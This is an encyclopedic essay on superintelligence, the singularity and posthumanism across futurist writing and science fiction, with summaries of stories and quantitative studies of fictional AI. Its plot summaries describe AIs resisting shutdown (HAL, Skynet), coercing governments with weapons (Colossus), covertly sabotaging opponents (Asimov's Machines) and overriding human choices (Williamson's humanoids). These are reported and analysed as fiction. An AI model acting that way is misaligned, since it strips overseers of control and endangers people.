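# Superhuman intelligence and the posthuman future in science fiction and futurist thought

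## What do "superintelligence", "singularity" and "posthuman" mean?

Superhuman intelligence and the posthuman future are subjects of both science fiction and futurism, the practice of reasoning about what technology may bring over decades or centuries. Writers in both fields consider that people might build, or become, minds far more capable than any human mind, and that human beings might change themselves so much that the word "human" no longer clearly fits. Samuel Butler wrote about the rise of machines in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and the American writer John Campbell published a story of machines improving on machines in 1932. From the 1960s onward, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers defined these ideas and made arguments about them. People can confuse the fiction with the arguments, and story events treated as observations about how the world works are called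 fictional evidence.

### Superintelligence

Later writers usually begin with the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the best human at every intellectual activity, so a program that no one can defeat at chess but that can do nothing else does not qualify.

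Designing machines was the intellectual activity that mattered most to Good, because an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would be designing them.

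He also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this condition, but the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) included it in *Technological Singularity*. Researchers now discuss the condition in terms of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is a mismatch between the two.

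In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. He dropped the requirement that it be a machine, and left open what it is made of (a digital computer, a network, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

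Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shortened the definition to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and this has become the usual wording. According to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, the book also counts a system of many smaller intellects if, as a whole, it far outperforms any existing mind or organisation across a wide range of very general fields. A future organisation could in principle qualify.

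None of these definitions specifies what "greatly" or "much smarter" amounts to. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) offered a rough scale. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers admitted that one could dispute the scale's assumption that intelligence is a single property by which different systems can be ranked. He also measured intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had any inner experience.

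### Four routes, and two kinds of superhuman mind

Good considered only machines. Vinge, in a paper he first gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
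- The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He grouped networks and interfaces as Intelligence Amplification, or IA, and thought this path would probably be much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain. He thought IA had already begun. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He had hoped IA would also be clearly safer, but concluded that he could not say so. Amplifying individuals might create a "rather sinister elite", and humans have an evolved habit of treating competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might lack.

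Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human". Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind run faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One day for the captors would last about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. If human minds have similar limits, speed alone will not overcome them either. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what might come, such as minds that could copy and merge pieces of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows.

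Bostrom (2003) adopted the distinction and the dog example in a set of questions and answers that the World Transhumanist Association published, but added a difficulty. A human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything that a computer can by following the steps one at a time, so it is unclear whether any calculation is beyond a sufficiently fast human. The argument does not apply to a dog, which cannot follow written instructions at any speed, and it does not show that the human would understand the result. But it suggests that the line between weak and strong superintelligence is blurrier for creatures that can read and write than the dog example implies.

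### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Physicists' models predict one at the centre of a black hole, and SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* traces the technological metaphor to this source. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann appeared to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge first used the word for his own idea in a 1983 opinion article, in a narrower sense that made superhuman intellect essential. He meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and older ways of predicting the future fail.

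The word then spread and took on more meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine. One of them, the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, is nearly the opposite of the others. He sorted most uses into three groups and noted that Vinge's own essay mixes several meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made the same three-way division in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which attached a modest and a strong claim to each meaning.

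**Accelerating change.** Technology helps people make better technology, so the pace of change rises and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. The strong claim, which Yudkowsky associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that progress follows smooth curves from which one can read off the dates of future inventions. A simple growth equation in Sandberg's review shows what such curves can and cannot deliver. Let X be the stock of knowledge and let it grow at the rate

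dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially. It doubles at fixed intervals for ever, and no date on the curve is special. Only if φ is greater than 1, so that each addition speeds up growth more than proportionally, does X reach infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone believes in literal infinity. The sensible reading, as Sandberg argued, is that the model stops applying somewhere before that date, perhaps because some abrupt change of regime has taken place. Acceleration by itself, then, does not give a singular moment.

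**Intelligence explosion.** This is Good's runaway, and Chalmers reserved the word "singularity" for it. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Chalmers distinguished it from a *speed* explosion. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of their machines with every two years of work, and that machines then take over as the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

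2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process first. The calculation doesn't involve the machines becoming more intelligent, and either explosion could happen without the other. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divided the idea by what the machines would need to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

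**A limit to prediction.** Once minds smarter than ours make the decisions, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version of this claim, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, just as anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who can't guess a single move can still predict who will win, so the example doesn't show absolute unpredictability. Bostrom also noted that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness and needs its own argument.

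According to Yudkowsky, the three modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that such a future is predictable and that smarter minds will not change the curve.

### Transhumanism and the posthuman

Vinge's last two routes are forms of human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond health or the normal range. The category has no sharp boundary. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003), for example, counts vaccination as an enhancement of the immune system. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. Its advocates in Bostrom's tradition stress that the same freedom protects anyone who declines enhancement. Bioconservatism is the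 opposing view that technology should not be used to alter human nature.

Transhumanists need not be optimists about technology. In the same essay, Bostrom made avoiding existential risk a condition of the transhumanist project. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Humanity would lose its potential in this sense if everyone survived under a regime that permanently prevented all further development.

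The futurist FM-2030, who named himself after the year he hoped to turn 100, used *transhuman* as shorthand for "transitional human", a being on the way from human to posthuman. The term is distinct from *transhumanist*, which means a supporter of transhumanism. FM-2030's signs of being transhuman included prostheses, plastic surgery and frequent world travel. Bostrom doubted that having cosmetic surgery or travelling constantly brings someone closer to being posthuman, and judged the concept too vague to settle who counts as transhuman.

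"Posthuman" has a firmer definition. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, named three central capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

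A posthuman is a being with at least one of these capacities far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. A 170-year-old woman in perfect health but with an ordinary mind would be posthuman without being superintelligent. Bostrom allowed in his earlier questions and answers that a wholly artificial intelligence could also be posthuman, although it had never been human. The word does not imply that humans have died out, despite its prefix.

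Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer by emulating the brain. It recurs throughout both the fiction and the philosophy as a proposed path to posthumanity. In the version Bostrom described, a machine would scan a brain finely enough to map the connections among its roughly 100 billion neurons and record the strength of each. A powerful computer would then simulate the brain by combining this map with neuroscientists' working models of every type of neuron. A gradual variant would replace neurons one at a time with implants or simulations until no biological cortex remained.

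### The other posthumanism

Literary and cultural theorists use "posthuman" differently. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes how information "lost its body", meaning that people came to think of it as separable from the material that carries it. She also traces the creation of the cyborg and the breakdown of what she calls the liberal humanist subject, the idea of a person as a self-contained individual who owns their body and abilities and is not subject to anyone else's will. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, helped to break down that idea.

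For Hayles, the posthuman is the view of the person that emerged in its place. *Posthumanity*, a page hosted by Stanford University, includes a passage from her work that sets out some of the view's assumptions. It assumes that informational pattern is more important than physical material, so having a biological body is an accident of history. It treats consciousness as a minor part of the person that is wrongly taken to be the main one. It also treats the body as the first prosthesis everyone learns to use, so replacing parts of it with other prostheses continues a process that began before birth. A person can hold this view without having any implants, which explains her remark, quoted in Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy*, that posthumanity "is already here" and that the remaining question is what kind of posthumans people will be.

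Hayles was describing this outlook, and she particularly disliked the version held by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had imagined moving a mind into a computer layer by layer, on the theory that a person is the pattern and not the machinery that supports it. According to Weiss's *Posthuman Pleasures*, Hayles argued that this image brings back the worst features of the liberal humanist subject. In her later book *My Mother Was a Computer*, she wrote of contesting for versions of the posthuman that acknowledge the importance of embodiment. Critical posthumanism in this sense questions the idea of "the human" and does not propose to upgrade anyone, and its adherents are often hostile to those who do. The transhumanism entry on the website Critical Posthumanism objects that transhumanists treat humanity as both the agent and the object of enhancement, which hides the question of whose idea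 of enhancement prevails and who gains.

Bostrom remarked in a footnote that Hayles uses "a completely different concept". He had been blunter in his questions and answers, where he said that writers who think a change of self-conception could make us posthuman have confused or corrupted the term, because only radical changes to brains and bodies would do it. Much of this quarrel is about a word, and neither side can settle it by insisting on its own usage. But the two sides also disagree in substance about embodiment. Bostrom replied to the charge of escapism that an upload could have a simulated body with all the sensations of a biological one. That answers the worry that its life would be impoverished, but not the prior question of whether a person is the kind of thing that a pattern in a computer could be.

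### What exists in late 2026

As of December 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so "superhuman" fairly describes their work in some fields. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so they now help design their successors, as Good imagined. Superintelligence requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, and no publicly known system does. Uploaded people and posthumans created by enhancing humans remain hypothetical.

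## What kinds of superhuman mind has science fiction imagined?

For more than 150 years, writers and film-makers have described minds that overtake ours. These minds differ mainly in what they want, how they came to exist and what happens to people afterwards. Few would count as superintelligent under a strict definition. HAL 9000 runs a single spaceship, and Karel Čapek's robots surpass their makers mainly in strength and stamina. They belong here because in each story people lose control to something more capable than themselves.

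### Machines that evolve past us

Samuel Butler imagined machines that want nothing. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper that he signed "Cellarius", he treated the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley as the primitive species of a "mechanical life" that had since developed far faster than animals do. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand.

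Machines don't breed, but people do it for them by keeping and improving the designs that work. Each improvement is useful, and many give the machine a little more power to regulate itself. Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for people. People would depend on machines more each year until the machines ruled, even if no machine plotted this and no person chose it. The machines would then keep people as people now keep horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated. Butler wanted every machine destroyed at once, and added that if this seemed impossible, the servitude had already begun.

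In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor persuades the people of an isolated country that machines may one day become conscious, since consciousness arose once before on a planet that had none. He answers the objection that machines can't reproduce unaided by pointing out that red clover can't either, because it needs bumblebees to pollinate it. The Erewhonians scrap every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years, a cut-off they agree on after a long argument over whether to keep a type of mangle used by washerwomen.

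It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. SF Encyclopedia calls it a remarkable prophecy. But after readers took the chapter on machines as a joke against the *Origin*, Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition look defensible.

In John Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines that have long been humanity's partners design better machines to fight off an alien invasion. Those machines design better ones in turn, ending with a being of pure force. It defeats the invaders, but humanity does not survive.

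### The workforce that rebels

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", though its robots are living workers made from artificial flesh. A company on a remote island sells them by the million, and its director, Domin, promises an end to poverty and toil. Robots take over the work, governments buy robot soldiers, and people stop having children. Helena, a visitor who pities the robots, persuades one of the company's scientists to make some of them more like human beings.

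Those robots lead the revolt. One of them, Radius, has an unusually good brain and announces that he wants to be people's master. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then learn that Helena has burned the instructions for making robots, so they face extinction too. In the last scene two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

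Radius has human wants because a person decided to make robots more human. Nothing in the play suggests that intelligence alone would have led him to want power. Čapek also gives the rebels a grievance that audiences recognise. *Enslaved Minds*, a study of AI and slavery that draws on the play, compares intelligent machines with human slaves, who rebelled justly, and suggests that the machines might be justified too. That argument applies only if the machines have interests that servitude frustrates. In many later rebellions on screen, including the one in the television series *Westworld*, the machines have such interests because human actors play them.

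### Machines that do harm by serving

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), one central brain on a distant planet runs all the "humanoids," sleek black robots. They never rebel against their single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after one of his earlier discoveries had led to a devastating war.

The humanoids arrive in a small American town offering free service, and they cook, clean and build better than anyone. Then they begin to stop people from driving, using sharp tools or doing any science that might be dangerous. They also treat unhappiness as a harm, so they operate on the brains of people who stay miserable. Sledge tries to destroy the central brain, fails, and wakes from surgery cheerful and convinced that he imagined the whole thing. Underhill, the main character, hastily assures the machines that he is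 perfectly happy, and is left with nothing to do but sit with his hands folded.

The humanoids never act against their directive as they understand it. They put protection above obedience, and the directive makes no exception for risks people choose to take. Sledge did not write quite what he meant, and a machine too powerful to correct is now carrying out his words on every inhabited planet it can reach.

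Isaac Asimov ranked his robots' duties in the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Asimov used the laws mainly to generate plots in which they misfire, though many readers have taken them as a safety proposal. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury is sent to fetch selenium from a pool where it would be in danger. The order is casually worded and therefore weak, while the robot's drive for self-preservation is unusually strong. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the two balance, while the men who sent it run short of time.

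In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines run the world economy and begin to make small errors. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law of Robotics from protecting individual people to protecting humanity as a whole, and they are quietly ruining the careers of people who oppose them, because humanity would be worse off without the Machines. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator who asked for Calvin's advice, is appalled that humanity has lost any say in its future. Calvin approves of what the Machines are doing and replies that humanity never really had a say.

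### Computers in conflict and in command

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has conflicting duties. The film barely explains why HAL kills four of the five astronauts aboard, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year does. HAL is designed to report accurately but has been ordered to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who are awake, and it begins to make mistakes. HAL has never slept and believes that disconnection is death, so when the two men consider disconnecting it, it kills to defend itself. The surviving astronaut removes its higher functions one by one while HAL pleads with him to stop.

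The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film of D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, is built to keep the peace and does so, which gives it as much in common with the humanoids as with any killer robot. The United States gives Colossus sole control of its nuclear missiles so that no human error can start a war. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link, and the two machines develop a shared language that no human can follow. When both governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country to force them to restore it. The merged system then announces that it will abolish war, famine and disease, and kill anyone who interferes. It expects that people will come to love it. The film ends with Forbin, the computer's designer, saying that they never will.

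Skynet, the defence network of the *Terminator* films, wants to survive. In the fullest early account, *Terminator 2* (1991), the system becomes self-aware, its alarmed operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. This motive is easily misremembered. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to write ethical dilemmas from its memory of famous stories, and the model produced a Skynet that attacks out of a logical duty to protect life on the planet, which is closer to Colossus's motive.

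### Minds with other concerns

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem thought a superior mind might find us uninteresting. *Golem XIV*, which he completed in 1981, consists of invented documents about an American military computer, including two of its lectures to scientists. The army builds a series of increasingly intelligent machines to plan its wars, and the fourteenth declines to take part. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* says it declines because it judges war to be illogical, but Lem's generals complain just as much that it has no interest in military supremacy.

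Golem tells its human audience that evolution does not work for their benefit, since organisms exist to pass on the genetic code and human reason is a by-product. It also describes higher levels of mind, separated by gaps that prevent communication. Eventually it stops talking, and the people who worked with it never learn whether it has moved up a level or broken down. Golem harms nobody who leaves it alone, but people lose their assumption that a greater intelligence would care to help, rule or fight them.

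Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superintelligences called Powers live in the outer reaches of the galaxy. Most deal with lesser civilisations for no more than a few years, then fall silent or turn to matters that nobody below them understands.

The exception is the Blight, an ancient Power that human researchers revive while exploring an abandoned archive. The researchers believe they are in control almost until the end. The Blight takes over people and whole civilisations and uses them as extensions of itself. Another Power, Old One, takes an interest in the humans who might stop it, and rebuilds a long-dead man, Pham Nuwen, to serve as its agent. Pham can never be sure which of his memories Old One invented, so even when a Power helps people,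 they can't tell exactly what it has done to them.

### Guardians

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote the best-known stories in which people live well under superintelligent machines. His Culture is a galactic civilisation of some thirty trillion people, and AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live. The people lack nothing. They can change sex at will and secrete mood-altering drugs from their own glands, and they do only the work they enjoy.

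Banks (1994), in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, explained why such machines would bother with people. Earlier AIs design the new ones within broad limits, so that they want to live, to experience and to understand, and find existence rewarding. He conceded that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but thought that good design could make cooperation more likely. The Culture also exploits no machine, because it automates dull jobs with computers too simple to be conscious, which removes the grievance that drives *R.U.R.*

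Banks also had an answer to the fear that an AI might turn the whole universe into copies of itself. He thought any self-respecting AI would find the idea boring, since a uniform universe would leave nothing to discover. This argument holds only for minds that already value novelty, as the Culture's do. He allowed that self-copying AIs do break out now and then in the Culture's galaxy, and supposed that wiser minds would reprogram and befriend them.

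*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, described the Culture as a liberal utopia whose darker parts may supply a critique of it. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly provokes a war with the Affront, a cruel neighbouring species, to justify reforming it. Machines are the novel's real protagonists, as Fetlińska observed in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, and the human characters do not grasp the main plot. The Minds are kinder than Asimov's Machines and more open about their power, but the people in their care could not take that power back.

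### People who become something else

In another line of fiction the superior minds are our descendants, or ourselves. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years. The Third Men, who are skilled at shaping living things, breed the Fourth as enormous brains housed in towers. These Great Brains want only knowledge. They enslave their makers, kill nearly all of them, and after ages of research realise that without bodies or ordinary feelings there are things they will never understand. So they design the Fifth Men, whole human beings of a higher order, to replace them. For Stapledon, intelligence is one capacity among several, and a species can have too much of it in proportion to the rest. (The state in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, published two years later, deliberately breeds most of its citizens to be less intelligent.)

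In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story that he expanded into a novel in 1985, one careless inventor, Vergil Ulam, engineers some of his own white blood cells to think. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out of the laboratory. The cells cure his ailments, discover that the body they live in is not the whole universe, and start to rebuild that body. They soon spread across North America and dissolve its people into a single living mass. They mean no harm and preserve the minds they absorb. Some of those minds prefer their new existence, though hardly anyone agreed to it beforehand.

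Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is much smaller in scale. Leon Greco, brain-damaged after nearly drowning under ice, receives an experimental hormone that regrows his neurons. Each dose makes him more intelligent. He evades the CIA with little effort, then loses interest in ordinary people because he wants to grasp the patterns behind everything, including his own mind. A second enhanced man, Reynolds, wants to use his intelligence to save the world. Both men are sane and understand each other's aims perfectly well, but they disagree about what their intelligence is for, and thinking harder brings them no closer to agreement. Reynolds regards Leon as an obstacle and destroys him.

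Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) begins in 2975, after humanity has split into software citizens, robots and biological people. Some of the biological people have altered themselves so much that they can no longer talk to one another, and one community has formed a chain of intermediate types, each able to understand the next. Radiation from two colliding neutron stars then makes Earth uninhabitable for biological people. The software citizens, some of them copies of people who once had bodies, set off across the galaxy and then through other universes. Yatima, a software citizen with no human parents, has no wish to rule anyone and eventually settles down to study mathematics.

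Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of the Macx family as software descended partly from automated companies takes over the solar system. These minds, which the humans call the Vile Offspring, dismantle the inner planets to build computers around the sun. People can't take part in their economy without giving up most of what makes them people. The family moves further and further from the sun. Its robot cat, Aineko, has become far more intelligent than any of them and has been manipulating them for years.

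### Writing a character cleverer than its author

All these writers faced the difficulty that authors can't write down thoughts they are unable to have. A novelist can partly get around this by spending a month on a plan that a character forms in a second, or by deciding on a solution first and then inventing the problem. These methods work for what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind run faster, but not for a better kind of mind, because extra time doesn't help an author reach ideas that are beyond human ability.

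Leon narrates Chiang's "Understand" and reports the results of his thinking. He invents a language in which one huge symbol can express what would otherwise take a book, and the reader learns what the language can do without ever seeing a word of it. In *Flowers for Algernon* (1959), an operation triples Charlie Gordon's intelligence. His progress reports go from misspelt to learned and back again, but even at their peak they show a human genius, which Daniel Keyes could imitate.

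Vinge thought that writers of hard science fiction were the first to confront the problem. They had once been able to put superhuman minds millions of years in the future. By the 1980s, their most honest extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future", and even empires within the solar system seemed to belong to a posthuman age. Vinge had faced the problem himself early in his career, when he submitted a story about a superhumanly intelligent person to Campbell, by then the most influential editor in the field. Campbell told him that Vinge couldn't write the story and that nobody else could either.

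Most writers therefore keep the superior mind at a distance. SF Encyclopedia lists many ways they do this, and the table includes several of its examples.

| Device | Work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow it down | Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | The laws of nature vary across the galaxy, and superintelligence can't function in the region that contains Earth |
| Skip over it | Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | Travellers in suspended time emerge to find that everyone else has gone, and never learn for certain where |
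| Ban it | Frank Herbert, *Dune* (1965) | A crusade long before the story began has outlawed thinking machines |
| Put it in the past | Stross, *Singularity Sky* (2003) | An AI has already scattered humanity among the stars |
| Stop short of it | David Marusek, *Counting Heads* (2005) | Society strains as the change approaches, but the story ends before it arrives |
| Watch from below | Poul Anderson, *Brain Wave* (1954) | Everyone's intelligence soars, and one viewpoint is that of a farmhand who was well below average before the change |

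The device a writer uses to limit superhuman minds often shapes the story's politics. Herbert named his crusade the Butlerian Jihad in a nod to *Erewhon*. A character in *Dune* explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines, which let other people with machines enslave them, though readers tend to remember the crusade as a war against rebellious robots. Vinge's zones leave room for heroes with human-level intelligence, which the future he predicted in his essays might not.

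### What researchers found when they counted

Because a handful of famous works can't show what is typical, several groups have coded larger samples. The usual summary is that fictional AI tends to be embodied, humanlike and hostile. The evidence is good for embodiment, fair for human likeness and surprisingly weak for hostility.

The most careful coding comes from Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. With seven specialists from Japan's association of science-fiction writers, they chose 115 artificial minds from works dated 1912 to 2019, 93 of which first appeared in novels or stories. Two experts rated each mind on features such as language, learning, friendliness and human shape. A cluster analysis, which groups cases with similar ratings, produced four types:

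- *Human* (46 cases), such as the robot boy Astro Boy and several of Asimov's robots;
- *Buddy* (26), conscious helpers in the form of vehicles or equipment, including HAL;
- *Infrastructure* (25), networked systems such as Skynet, none of them from before 1970;
- *Machine* (18), inflexible devices with little language or awareness.

The human type was the largest, at 40%. Physical presence averaged above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every type except Infrastructure, where it was 0.61. Average friendliness ranged from 0.56 for buddies to 0.84 for the human type, and even the group that includes Skynet averaged 0.82. These figures don't suggest that most fictional AIs are hostile, but they can't settle the question because the specialists looked for variety and took only the most distinctive AI from each work. The sample is therefore more useful for showing the range of possibilities than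 for estimating how common each one is.

Films seem darker at first. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) found 113 films about robots or AI on the Internet Movie Database. They used a program to sort passages from 565 pages of plot synopses into six classes by shared vocabulary. The largest class, which they named "antagonist", held 27% of the classified text, and "support", in which AI helps people, held 22%.

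Neither figure is a share of films. The words most typical of the antagonist class include "grab", "door", "gun" and "truck", and much of its text comes from the *Terminator* series. The support class is largely *Star Wars*, with "falcon" and "imperial" among its typical words. A long franchise with detailed synopses counts for more than a single quiet film, so the figures partly reflect how much fans write about fights.

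Sermanet and colleagues studied why fictional machines go wrong. Their language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misinterpreted instructions were the most common reason, at 14.8%, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6% and conflicting goals at 11.9%. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and lack of empathy for 0.5%. If that is even roughly right, fiction contains far more machines like Williamson's humanoids and HAL than like Skynet. But the figures depend on the model's tagging and on its memory, which had already proved wrong about Skynet's motive. The paper also reports that fictional machines acted as human raters would wish only 21.2% of the time, but that figure comes from six works, one of which, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is not fiction.

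*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* draws on 300 fictional and non-fictional works and pairs each hope with a fear: immortality with the loss of one's identity, ease with obsolescence, gratification with alienation from other people, and dominance with uprising. "With Folded Hands" moves from ease to obsolescence without any change in the machines. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, offers reasons why so many fictional machines have bodies. People treat themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need something for an actor to play. Stories also need conflict, so a world where nothing goes wrong is hard to make interesting. These explanations come from expert judgement, not from coding a sample of works.

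The samples also share large gaps. Of the 115 minds that Osawa and colleagues analysed, 107 came from Japan or the United States, and none came from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or China. In *Visions of AI in Popular Culture*, Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues (2023) deliberately studied only Western films and series, and the Royal Society covered the English-speaking West.

Japan shows how much the choice of country could matter. British newspapers often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator, while the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. Japanese fiction also gives intelligent machines bodies, but more often portrays them as friends or tools than as servants. In *Beatless*, by Satoshi Hase, one of Osawa's co-authors, an AI that runs much of society's infrastructure acts through a humanoid called Lacia and uses people's social instincts,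 including those about gender, to steer them.

All the counts cover only artificial minds, so we learn almost nothing from them about Stapledon's Great Brains, Ulam's cells or Leon Greco. None of them separates machines that exceed human intelligence from the rest, so C-3PO, the translator in *Star Wars*, counts as much as a mind that runs a planet.

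## How did ideas pass between novelists, scientists and futurists?

Two people can reach the same idea without reading each other. In 1921 an American magazine printed a story by Clement Fézandie about cloning, genetic engineering and the possibility of bringing a human embryo to term inside a cow. Less than two years later the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that most babies would one day grow outside their mothers' bodies. *Biotechnology and Speculative Fiction* traces Fézandie's story to the tissue cultures of the French Nobel laureate Alexis Carrel, which Haldane, as a working scientist, could have learned about without reading the story.

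A citation, a writer's own testimony or a borrowed name is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two works. Such evidence supports several links in the history of superhuman minds, both from fiction to science and futurist thought and in the other direction.

### Haldane's lecture and its readers

Haldane gave his prediction in a lecture to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, on 4 February 1923. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1923) cast much of the forecast as an essay by a student 150 years in the future, a novelist's device. By then, ectogenesis (growing fetuses in artificial wombs) is used everywhere, and fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman". In the passage quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis*, the student has misgivings about the effect on family life. Haldane also expected disgust, writing that people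 greet every physical invention as a blasphemy and every biological one as a perversion.

The lecture became a bestseller and launched a series of short books about the future. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in the same series with *Icarus* (1924), named after Daedalus's son, who flew too close to the sun. Russell argued that unless people became kinder, new technology would mainly help them harm one another.

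The crystallographer J. D. Bernal was more ambitious than Haldane. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he imagined people who spend their first 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, then replace their organs with machinery and finally link their brains electrically into a compound mind. According to Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bernal followed Haldane in imagining artificial wombs. He also drew on Haldane's 1927 essay "The Last Judgment", in which humanity's descendants on Venus look back on the end of the Earth, and adopted its idea that space travel would split humanity into separate species.

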